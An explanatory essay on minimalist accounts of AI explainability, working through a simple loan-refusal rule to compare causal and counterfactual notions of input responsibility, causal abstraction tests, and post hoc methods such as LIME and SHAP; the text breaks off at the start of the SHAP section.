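# Minimalist accounts of AI explainability: which inputs mattered, and why

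## What does the minimalist account of explainability say?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is explainable if people can understand why it behaves as it does. Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about how much understanding this requires. The minimalist account is one of the less demanding answers. It counts a system as explainable if someone can name the elements most likely responsible for an output and give plausible reasons why the system would treat them as relevant. They don't have to trace the whole chain of causes. The account comes from *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which the legal scholar Michael Da Silva goes on to argue against making explainability a general requirement.

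### Models, inputs and opacity

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a standard from two international bodies, defines input data as the data for which an AI system calculates an output, and a prediction as the system's primary output, whether or not it concerns the future. The model is the part of the system that calculates the output. In machine learning, developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers instead of writing the model's rule by hand. They then run a training procedure that changes those numbers until the model's outputs match a set of past examples well enough. After training, the model calculates an output for each new input by arithmetic.

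In a simple example, a lender's model receives three yes/no inputs about each applicant: low income (L), high debt (H) and a missed payment (M). The model refuses the loan if L is true and at least one of H and M is true. Otherwise it approves the loan. In logical notation, the rule for refusal is L ∧ (H ∨ M), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Of the eight possible combinations of inputs, the model refuses three: L and H only, L and M only, and all three together. The applicant in this example has all three, so the model refuses her.

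Anyone can follow that rule, but a deep learning model is much harder to follow. It passes the input through many layers of small calculations, and the useful patterns are spread across thousands or billions of numbers. An engineer can print all of those numbers and still not find where the model combines low income with high debt. ISO/IEC calls this kind of AI "subsymbolic", meaning that it relies on an implicit encoding of information derived from experience or raw data. A large network could behave exactly like the lender's three-input rule without anyone at the lender having seen the rule written down.

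Opacity is the difficulty of knowing how a system works or why it produced an output. Da Silva lists several sources of it. The layers of a deep network can hide the relevant processing steps, and some medical tools keep adapting to new data after their release, so their behaviour shifts in ways their makers did not predict. Knowledge can also be lost when programmers translate ordinary language into code and back, even in simple software. He distinguishes opacity from what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to model. A lender could know precisely how its model uses missed payments but have no good evidence that missed payments predict default, and more insight into the model would not supply that evidence.

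### Two routes to an explanation, and two scopes

One response to opacity is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, as the lender's rule is. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) give decision trees and regression models as common examples and write that such a model is itself the explanation.

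The alternative is to keep the opaque model and use a second method to produce a post hoc explanation. Often that method needs no access to the model's interior and works by submitting chosen inputs and observing the outputs. One version builds a simpler model to imitate the opaque one. Da Silva points out that this simpler model can be fitted to the opaque model's outputs instead of to the original data. It may then reproduce the outputs but misdescribe how the opaque model arrived at them, a kind of error that an inherently interpretable model does not have.

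Explanations can also be local, covering one output or a small group of outputs, or global, covering the whole system. Phillips and colleagues illustrate the difference with logistic regression, a statistical model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is a global explanation, and applying those weights to one person's values gives a local explanation of that person's result. For the lender, L ∧ (H ∨ M) is a global explanation, and an account of why this applicant did not get her loan is a local one.

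### Da Silva's definition, clause by clause

Da Silva starts from what advocates of explainable AI say they want. On his reading, most of them call a system explainable only if someone can describe the mechanisms by which it reached a decision, the rules behind the decision, and how particular inputs triggered those rules. He then looks for the least that such an advocate could accept and states it in one dense sentence, whose parts matter separately.

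It first requires that someone be "capable of providing" an account, so the lender must be able to explain the refusal, whether or not the applicant ever hears the explanation. It also does not specify an audience. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a more recent specification, ties explainability to "a given human audience" that can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour. Da Silva complains that existing standards do not settle whether a physician must actually understand a tool or only be able to understand it, but his own minimum does not settle this either.

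The person must be able to give "a general account of its operations", obtained through either transparent design or secondary algorithms. An opaque model can therefore qualify if a good enough post hoc method exists for it.

The first condition is that an explanation must identify "the elements most likely to be responsible for an outcome". "Elements" usually means inputs, although Da Silva also writes of mechanisms and rules. "Most likely" means the explanation can be an estimate, but it has to be a good estimate of what in fact produced the refusal. If the lender blamed the applicant's postcode, which the model never receives, the explanation would fail this condition.

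The second condition requires "plausible reasons why the AI would view them as apt". Read literally, this credits the software with a point of view, but "would treat them as relevant" carries the same content without doing so. The more important question is whether the reasons are supposed to explain the system's behaviour or to help someone judge it. Da Silva's surrounding text suggests both. He writes that advocates want to know what produced the outcome and to be assured that the mechanisms, rules and inputs are "well-chosen".

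Da Silva's reply to a reviewer shows why a minimalist explanation needs both conditions. The reviewer objected that SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method that gives each input a number for its contribution to one output, summarises the key predictors without identifying the causal mechanism that links them to the result. Da Silva agrees, and answers that such numbers belong to a broader process that first identifies the likely elements and then seeks plausible reasons for their influence. The scores alone therefore meet at most one of the two conditions.

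A complete minimalist explanation for the refused applicant could be that the refusal most likely resulted from her low income together with her high debt and missed payment. A low income leaves less money for repayments, her existing debt already takes up part of that money, and a missed payment suggests that she has had trouble keeping up before. A loan officer could say this after reading the rule, or after using a post hoc method on a network whose rule nobody can read. The officer does not need to know that the model refuses only applicants with low incomes, or that either high debt or a missed payment would have been enough alongside low income. The reasons only have to be plausible, so the officer also does not need to have checked that the model learned these patterns from records of actual defaults.

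Da Silva explicitly says that an explanation can qualify without a complete causal story, one that would trace what every part of the tool did to bring about every result. He takes no position on whether the explanation covers a single case or the whole system, whether it is available before the decision or only afterwards, or precisely what technical data it must rest on.

Even so, the standard excludes some systems. Da Silva's examples of promising but opaque tools include deep learning systems that detect suicidal thoughts early and ones that tailor recommendations for treatment-resistant depression. He suggests such tools might improve care even if nobody could say with high probability which inputs contributed most, or plausibly explain how. They would then fail the minimalist account, but he wants to keep the option of using them.

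### Why so weak a definition?

Da Silva offers this definition while arguing against a strong explainability requirement. His main opponent, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, holds that organisations may use AI for decisions that affect people's vital interests only if they can explain those decisions. Da Silva rejects that requirement for at least lower-risk medical AI, arguing that rigorous testing and institutional review can be enough. He uses a weak definition of explainability because he follows the principle of charity, which calls for interpreting an opposing view in its most defensible form. If "explainable" meant a complete causal story, hardly any deep learning system would pass, and the requirement would look absurd from the outset. He says his weak definition fits what many advocates profess to want and leaves them more room to argue than other accounts would.

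Charity also has a strategic benefit, because an objection that defeats a requirement for this little explanation may also defeat a requirement for more. This seems true of the objection that such requirements keep accurate tools out of use, since a stricter requirement would keep out more of them. It is less clear for the objection that explanations do not help the people who receive them. An advocate could concede that a rough list of likely factors helps nobody and still maintain that a full account of the mechanism would.

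Da Silva predicts that the account "will remain controversial", and defends it as the most generous fair reading of his opponents, not as the correct analysis of the word "explainability". There may be no correct analysis. ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, where explainability, interpretability and transparency are used for overlapping ideas, and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term for practical purposes. It is also still an open question to what extent AI systems have to be explainable before people may use them, and Buijsman (2026) begins *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* by asking it.

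### A scale of standards

It is possible to ask for less than the minimalist account does. NIST's report proposes four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. The first, called Explanation, requires a system to deliver or contain accompanying evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Phillips and colleagues write that this principle, by itself, is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible", so a system can satisfy it by giving a false reason.

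The first principle is useful here because it isolates the least demanding end of the scale, but it is only part of NIST's view. The second principle requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation, and the third that the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process. The fourth requires that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

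| Standard | What someone must supply | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| A reason attached (first principle of Phillips and colleagues) | Some evidence or reason, with no demand that it be accurate | "Refused because of your postcode" would pass, although the model never receives a postcode |
| The minimalist account (Da Silva) | The elements most likely responsible, and plausible reasons for their influence | Low income, with high debt and a missed payment, each of which bears on the ability to repay |
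| Mechanism and rule | How the system works, and which rule the inputs triggered | The model refuses when income is low and either debt is high or a payment is missing |
| A complete causal story | How and why every element of the system contributed to the outcome | Every calculation between the three inputs and the refusal |

The second row of the table differs from the top row in requiring the explanation to be probably correct about what produced the output. Further down, the explanations mostly become more complete. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* makes the same distinction between correctness and completeness in a design principle for explanations that guide action.

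*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) accepts "reduced completeness rather than reduced correctness" in explanations. The users whose views informed this principle wanted explanations tied to the context of care and expressed no wish to learn how the algorithm works. The minimalist account's first condition, saying which inputs mattered, fits the principle well, but the second, saying why they mattered, fits less securely because a plausible reason can be wrong.

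Da Silva's article separates the minimalist account from an account of mechanism and rule less sharply than a table would. He sometimes calls his own definition mechanistic, and he allows that a reader could take him to be answering calls for strong mechanistic explanation. But his stated minimum is weaker than that, because someone can identify the likely elements and give sensible reasons for their influence without knowing the rule that combines them.

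### A forerunner from 2017

Six years earlier, a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists had proposed something close to the first condition. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, examined when US law requires people to explain their decisions and what those explanations contain. The occasions varied widely, but the content was fairly constant: whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. From this they drew a governing principle. An explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input was "determinative or influential" on the output. To do so, it should answer at least one of these questions:

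- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

None of this requires looking inside the system. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no need to follow the flow of bits through a computer, just as courts do not ask for the signals in a witness's neurons. If the legal question is whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed and compare the results. A different outcome is evidence that race played a role, and the lender does not have to reveal its trade secrets.

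The minimalist account separates the explanation system from the AI system. For an input x, the AI system produces a prediction ŷ. The explanation system supplies a human-readable rule, eₓ, which produces its own prediction ỹ from the same input. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ and ŷ agree at x and under small changes to x. Investigators can then measure how often an explanation system is faithful and find the cases where it is not. A regulator could require explanations for a certain proportion of decisions instead of all of them.

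The group judged explanations of this kind generally feasible, but harder to give when a system's inputs don't match the terms people use. An AI system may take in pixel values or tens of thousands of medical variables, while a court wants an explanation in terms of age, gender or hypertension. Someone has to specify those terms and give the system examples to learn them from, which is hard if the relevant terms emerge only during a lawsuit. The lender's three inputs already have names, so this problem doesn't arise.

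Unlike Da Silva, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for the time being, the law hold AI systems to a standard of explanation similar to the one it applies to people. They also have no counterpart to Da Silva's second condition. An explanation in their sense describes an input's influence and leaves others to assess its relevance. They do discuss relevance, with the example of a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon, but they treat irrelevance as a reason to suspect an error and demand an explanation. Da Silva's account makes some of that assessment part of the explanation.

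Their questions can also have different answers. The lender could reasonably list income, debt and the missed payment as the main factors in the refusal. But the model would still have refused the applicant if she had cleared her debt and changed nothing else.

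## When is an input responsible for an output?

The lender's model refuses a loan when the applicant has a low income (L) and either high debt (H) or a missed payment (M), which can be written L ∧ (H ∨ M). This applicant had all three, so clearing her debt alone would not have changed the decision. It is still natural to count the debt among the reasons. Whether it belongs in an explanation that meets the minimalist account's first condition depends on what "responsible" means. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions, and the debt counts as responsible under some but not others.

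### Some information about a causal history

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car jointly cause a crash. Each has causes of its own, going back to the driver's childhood and the building of the road. A complete explanation of the crash would describe that entire history. Lewis thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey so much, so people always give only part of it.

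An explanation can give only a small part of the causal history. It can name a single cause, the general kind of process at work, or something that the history does not contain. If a CIA agent happens to be present at a statesman's sudden death, a listener who is told it was "just coincidence" learns that no plot was involved. Even the explanation in the old joke, where a doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", passes Lewis's test, because it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and the merchants secretly give each patient a real sedative. By the same test, the refused applicant learns something about why she was refused if she is told "it was something in your finances, not your postcode".

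If Lewis is right, an explanation can leave out most of the causal story without being defective, so the minimalist account can't be dismissed for doing so. But his thesis is too permissive to define the first condition. The causal history of the crash includes the birth of the driver's grandmother, and that of the refusal includes the lender's electricity supply. Lewis doesn't claim that all such information is equally valuable, but to pick out particular elements, the first condition needs an account of what makes something a cause.

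In Lewis's counterfactual account, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened, or would have been much less probable, without that cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls this the best-known counterfactual analysis of causation.

### Changing one input at a time

The philosopher James Woodward turned the counterfactual idea into something closer to an experimental procedure by defining causes through interventions. An intervention changes one variable without changing the other variables that cause the effect. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, even if nobody carries it out.

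With people and economies such interventions are often impossible, but with a model they are cheap. Stanford AI Lab, in a post on causal explanation methods, notes that the act of giving a model an input can itself count as an intervention on the input variable. The lender can run the applicant's record again with one entry altered:

- With L set to false, the model approves the loan.
- With H set to false, it still refuses, because of the missed payment.
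- With M set to false, it still refuses, because of the debt.
- With H and M both set to false, it approves.

Only the low income made a difference when tested alone. The debt and the missed payment made a difference only as a pair.

Interventions also separate causes from associations. Suppose that people in one postcode tend to have low incomes. The model will refuse many of them, and an analyst who correlates postcodes with refusals will find a strong link, although the model never receives a postcode. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, object to standard measures of feature importance because a feature can be correlated with an output when both depend on something else. Calling such a feature "important" would mislead anyone who acted on it.

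Woodward holds that an explanation has to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It consists of a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y, together with the actual value of X. The generalisation has to be at least approximately true and give the right result both for the actual case and for at least one intervention that would have produced a different outcome. These conditions are easy to meet. "The model refuses people with low incomes and approves everyone else" meets them for the refused applicant, because it correctly gives both her refusal and the approval she would have received with a higher income. Yet it is wrong about one of the eight possible combinations of inputs, since the model approves people whose only problem is a low income.

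### A list of factors and a rule

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies Woodward's definition to AI. Let b be an opaque model, X₁ the actual input and ε a tolerated error. An explanation of the output b(X₁) is a generalisation G that satisfies two requirements:

- G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε, so G gets the actual case right.
- For at least one other input X₂ with b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁), G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, so G also gets right a case with a different output.

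Here the causes are the model's inputs and the effects are its outputs, regardless of what causes what in the world. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, not the other way round, but in a program that calculates heights from shadows, the shadow's length explains the output.

This definition requires more than the first condition, because a list of influential inputs contains no G. Buijsman therefore denies that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classification, are full explanations. They show which pixels are relevant but not how those pixels lead to the output. He still thinks the maps are valuable because they can reveal that something is wrong, as when a map highlights the sky though the model is supposed to be detecting tanks.

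He makes the same complaint about a counterfactual explanation given alone, which states only what change in the inputs would have changed the output. "If the baseball had been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain the breakage, but only because the listener supplies the rule that glass breaks above a certain speed of impact. "If the Earth had been heavier, the window would not have broken" can also be true, because the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it explains almost nothing to someone who doesn't know the physics. A loan applicant who is told that she would have been approved with a higher income will likewise infer some rule about incomes and loans, and may infer the wrong one.

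Buijsman finds the gap even in a tool that gives both rules and counterfactuals. In one example, the tool gives the rule that the model denies a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car. It also gives the counterfactual that an income above 900 would lead to approval. An applicant with an income of 850 can't tell from either statement whether the model would approve the loan.

Experiments give this view partial support. In a study by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), which Buijsman cites, participants saw decisions made by a system that recommended insulin doses. Those who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better at identifying the relevant factor or predicting the system's behaviour than those who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule identified the factor significantly more often but predicted no better. The researchers suspected that their rules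 were too narrow to help with prediction, because each covered a single decision. The result is fairly encouraging for the first condition, which requires only that people identify factors, although the participants apparently needed a rule to do so.

Once G exists, Buijsman compares explanations by their depth, for which he draws four criteria from the philosophy of science:

- **Accuracy.** G should make few errors. L ∧ (H ∨ M) is deeper than "low incomes are refused" because it gets all eight combinations right instead of seven.
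- **Breadth.** G should cover many cases, including other models where possible. One image classifier recognised a fish, the tench, by the fingers of the anglers holding it. The explanation that an irrelevant feature went together with the label in the training data also covers a recruitment system that rejects women for engineering jobs.
- **Abstractness.** If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, "it pecked because the light was red" is better than "because the light was scarlet". Scarlet implies red, but red doesn't imply scarlet, and the more abstract statement is right about more cases.
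- **Specificity.** An explanation should leave out alternatives that had no bearing on the case. "It pecked because of something stimulating", where that means red, or food, or a tickle on the chin, is more abstract again, but worse.

Buijsman gives specificity priority over abstractness. The lender could replace H (high debt) and M (missed payments) with one variable, "a poor credit record", which is true if either is true. For an applicant with high debt and no missed payments, this is needlessly vague, and "high debt" is better. For the applicant with both problems, the combined variable has a clear advantage because changing it reverses the refusal, while changing H or M alone does not. Which variables count as responsible can therefore depend on how the explainer divides up the inputs.

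### Degrees of responsibility

Under the simplest counterfactual test, neither the refused applicant's debt nor her missed payment caused the refusal, although the model would have approved her if both had been absent. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) discusses the same problem with an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote would not change the result, so by this test no one's vote causes the victory.

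They build on a definition of actual causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Informally, A is a cause of B if both happened and B depends on A, either in the actual situation or in a version of it with certain other variables changed. If five of the eleven voters had chosen the other candidate, each remaining vote would have been decisive, so each vote in the 11–0 election was a cause. The applicant's debt was a cause too, because it would have been decisive if she had not missed a payment.

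Without restrictions, this would make almost anything a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, in the contingency, B still happens as long as A does, even when the variables on the path from A to B return to their actual values. In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and the definition counts her throw as a cause but not Billy's. In the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's throw would be decisive, but only because his rock would then hit the bottle. In fact it didn't, and once that fact is held fixed, his throw doesn't break the bottle.

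Chockler and Halpern assign each cause a degree of responsibility. If A is a cause of B, its degree is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before B depends on A. If A is not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for every winning vote, so each has a degree of 1. "Responsibility" is not a moral term here, since the definition ignores a person's intentions and the alternatives they had.

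For the lender's model the calculation is short. Low income is decisive as things stand, so k is 0 and its degree is 1. High debt becomes decisive after one change, the removal of the missed payment, so its degree is 1/2. The missed payment gets 1/2 in the same way. The other applicants whom the model refuses get different numbers:

| Refused applicant | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
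| Has all three problems | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Has low income and high debt only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Has low income and a missed payment only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a missed payment to the applicant's record halves the debt's degree of responsibility, even though the debt is unchanged and the record is worse. The degree falls because it reflects whether other causes could have taken the debt's place. It doesn't measure how bad the debt is or what share of the refusal is due to it, and the rows don't add up to 1. Shapley values, which underlie the SHAP scores discussed earlier, do divide a fixed total among the inputs.

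Degrees of responsibility also depend on the steps between input and output. Suppose the lender's program checks for high debt first and checks the payment history only if it finds none. It refuses exactly the same people, but for the applicant with all three problems it never reads the missed payment. Like Billy's rock, the missed payment then has a degree of responsibility of 0. Tests that only alter inputs and record outputs cannot distinguish the two programs. Anyone who relies on such tests can therefore assess responsibility only relative to the input–output rule, which the minimalist account seems to allow, since it accepts post hoc methods.

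### What "most likely" adds

Chockler and Halpern calculate degrees of responsibility on the assumption that everything relevant about the situation is known, so a degree of 1/2 does not mean a 50 per cent chance that the debt was a cause. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. One has live bullets, nine have blanks, and none of them knows which he has. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But as far as each marksman knows, he has a one in ten chance of being the cause. Chockler and Halpern call the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knows, the degree of blame, which in this case is 1/10 for every marksman.

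"Most likely" in Da Silva's first condition concerns this kind of uncertainty. The loan officer who uses a post hoc method on an opaque network is like someone who knows there was a live round but has only some evidence about who fired it.

The two quantities can also rank the same inputs differently. Suppose the officer is 80 per cent confident that the model follows L ∧ (H ∨ M) and gives a 20 per cent chance to H ∧ M, a rule that ignores income and refuses anyone with both high debt and a missed payment. Debt was a cause of this refusal under either rule, so the officer can be certain that it was a cause. Low income was a cause only under the first rule, so its probability is 0.8. The expected degree of responsibility, however, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for low income and 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for debt. Debt is therefore more likely to have been a cause, but low income has more responsibility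 on average. Da Silva's wording fits the ranking by probability better, though the ranking by expected responsibility would usually be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change.

### Why this and not that?

People rarely want either ranking in full. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and found that people hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Lewis had observed much the same about the phrase "the cause". People who blame the crash on the bald tyre, the drunkenness or the driver's upbringing can agree completely about its causal history and disagree only about which part matters for their purposes, which might be to find the most blameworthy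 part or the one that is easiest to fix.

Miller also found that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they don't state the alternative, and the answer depends on it. If the applicant asks why the model refused her instead of approving her, low income is a good answer, since it alone was decisive. But she may be asking why the model refused her when it approved a neighbour with an equally low income. The neighbour must have neither high debt nor a missed payment, so the answer is her debt and her missed payment. Low income is not part of the answer, even though its degree of responsibility is 1.

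Buijsman therefore wants every explanation to name its contrast, in the form "this input instead of that one explains this output instead of that one". He notes that widely used feature attribution methods often use the model's average output as the contrast without letting the user choose. Da Silva's wording of the first condition doesn't mention a contrast, so the loan officer can answer a question that the applicant did not ask.

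Miller's review gives reason for caution about any standard built on likelihood. People care whether an explanation is true and likely, but the most likely explanation is not always the best one for them, and they find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without an underlying cause. For example, "Most applicants like you are refused" might be true and well supported but tell a refused applicant very little about why she was refused.

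### When the inputs are too small to name

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, but a list of the most responsible pixels would be useless to a doctor who wants to know why a model detected pneumonia. Sani and colleagues propose explaining such outputs through high-level features that a person can recognise, such as fluid around the lung or the colour of a bird's wing. They apply an algorithm to images that people have labelled with these features, to infer which features may cause the model's prediction and which are only associated with it. The resulting graph is deliberately coarser than the model's actual calculation, which uses pixels. It also describes general patterns in the model's behaviour, whereas the first condition concerns a single outcome.

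An explanation is not worse just because it is coarse. Yao (2021) argues in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* that different levels of description reveal different places to intervene. Someone who wants a different classification for similar images should look at the features, while someone who wants to change the model's behavior in general may need to look at the distribution of labels in its training data.

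But a coarse description can be false. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares deep learning models with the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small, densely connected variables interact, and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. Under the theory of causal abstraction, a simple causal model is a true summary of a network if the effects of changing the model's parts match the effects of changing the corresponding parts of the network.

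Stanford AI Lab explains the test with a small network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines the two results. To check this, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Work through the hypothesis for the inputs 1, 3 and 5. The intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Do the same for 4, 5 and 6. The intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15.
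3. Return to the first calculation and replace its intermediate sum, 4, with the 9 from the second. The hypothesis now predicts an output of 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the real network on both sets of inputs, copy the internal state that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from the second run into the first, and see whether the output is 14.

An output of 14 is evidence that this state functions as the intermediate sum. If such swaps, called interchange interventions, give the predicted result for all inputs, they establish the match. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that give the predicted result. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score badly on this measure.

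The same test could show whether a network had learned the lender's rule in the form L ∧ (H ∨ M), with an internal state that represents a poor credit record. A researcher would run the network on one applicant whose only problem is low income and another whose only problem is high debt. The network approves both. If copying the suspected state from the second run into the first makes the network refuse, that is good evidence that the state plays the proposed role, because neither applicant would have been refused without the swap.

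The word "corresponding" is a weakness in the test. A real network usually doesn't represent a concept in one place, so researchers need a mapping from patterns of internal activity to the variables of the simple model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) observe that most studies use linear mappings, on the hypothesis that networks encode features linearly, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. They prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that if the mapping can be arbitrarily powerful, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Every simple model would then count as a true summary of every network, so passing the test would give no information about how a particular network works.

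Restricting the mappings requires an assumption about how networks store information, but without a restriction the test is trivial. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy without the linear restriction. Their result doesn't affect claims about named inputs, such as that her low income was decisive, because anyone can check those by rerunning the model. It does affect the claim that a network diagnosed pneumonia because it had internally represented fluid around the lung, since that claim is only as well supported as the assumption behind the mapping.

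### Does a mathematical function have causes?

A more basic objection to all of this is that a trained model is a mathematical function, and mathematical facts don't have causes. Nothing causes 2 + 2 to equal 4. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman accepts this objection and revises his 2022 causal reading. He argues that people want to understand the software, which he doesn't identify with the electrical events in one machine because the same software can run on many. On his view, explaining its outputs is more like explaining something in mathematics than in physics.

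Buijsman keeps the counterfactuals. A different input would still have led to a different output, and explanations can still display that pattern. But the direction of explanation is lost. Causes explain effects and not the reverse, whereas an equation can be read both ways, and some tools start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that would produce it. He recovers the direction from the order of execution. In any run of the program, earlier steps set the values that later steps use, so overwriting the output at the end would leave the input unchanged.

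That solution relies on physical runs of the program, and the opposing view starts from them. Erasmus and colleagues (2021), whom Buijsman quotes, describe feeding a mammogram into a network and the operations of each layer as causal processes. This seems the more natural reading of the first condition. The applicant is asking about a refusal that happened on a particular day because a particular computer carried out a calculation. Someone could have intervened on that calculation by altering a value in memory. If a hardware fault had turned an approval into a refusal, the function would not explain the result, because it gives an approval. Buijsman acknowledges that the abstract model and the running program agree only if there are no bugs or malfunctions.

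When the machine works properly, both readings give the same answers about inputs. They differ on facts that no single run produces. A theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) shows that three common statistical definitions of fairness between groups cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why a lender who satisfies one definition keeps failing another. No applicant's income or debt is responsible for that failure, and no change to a single application would alter it.

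## How are the responsible inputs found, and can the results be trusted?

The lender's model has only three yes/no inputs, so an analyst can learn everything about its behaviour by running all eight possible records. Twenty yes/no inputs would give 1,048,576 records, and nobody can run every possible photograph through an image classifier. Analysts of larger models must therefore estimate which inputs mattered. They mostly use local approximation with LIME, Shapley values calculated with SHAP, counterfactual search or, for images, heat maps.

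The refused applicant, who has a low income (L), high debt (H) and a missed payment (M), is a useful test case. We know her refusal follows from the rule L ∧ (H ∨ M), so we can check what a method gets right and what it leaves out.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the model's interior. An analyst takes these steps:

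1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, for an image they are patches of similar pixels, and for the applicant they are her three adverse entries.
2. Make many altered copies of the case with some parts switched off at random. A word disappears, a patch turns grey, or an entry changes from true to false.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the outputs.
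4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a chosen number of parts, and report its coefficients.

The fitted model g minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f is the opaque model, the sum is over the altered copies z, and the weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on posts outside its training data. The explanation for one post listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. The list of influential words was enough to reveal this fault without a complete causal explanation.

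For the refused applicant, the result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they fall so fast that only copies with a single change count, low income gets a coefficient of 1 and the other two entries get 0. If all eight records count equally, low income gets 0.75, and the debt and the missed payment get 0.25 each. The debt gets 0 in the first case because clearing it alone would not have changed the decision, even though its degree of responsibility is 1/2. An analyst who allowed only one input in the explanation would report low income with either weighting. The applicant could not tell from that explanation that these choices had been made.

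When there are too many possible copies to run them all, the result also depends on which ones are randomly sampled. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies carry little weight. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty, since another random draw could produce different coefficients.

More copies would reduce that uncertainty but not remove the limits of a linear model. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow an example from Miller about someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings would not change the person's mind, since the creature has probably lost one, but two wings would suggest a fly. The effect of a missing wing therefore depends on how many are missing. The person would accept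 that the creature was a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. Separate coefficients for legs and wings cannot express that condition.

The lender's model has the same kind of interaction. With all eight records weighted equally, LIME's linear model gives 0.5, halfway between refusal and approval, for someone whose only problem is a low income. The real model approves that person. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a highly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

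Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and call LIME's output a rationalisation. A straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere, so the coefficients for one refused applicant will not hold for the next. This need not be a fault when explaining a single outcome. The lender's model refuses some people with low incomes because of their debt and others because of a missed payment, so correct explanations of those refusals should differ. The objection does apply when a loan officer presents one applicant's coefficients as the model's general policy. Mittelstadt and colleagues reasonably insist that people who receive an approximation need to know where it holds and where it fails.

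### SHAP: dividing the difference from a baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain or cost among the participants. Babic and colleagues explain them with a shared taxi. If Alice books, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Each person pays the average of the costs they add in the two cases, so Alice pays (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob pays (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50 of the $20 fare.

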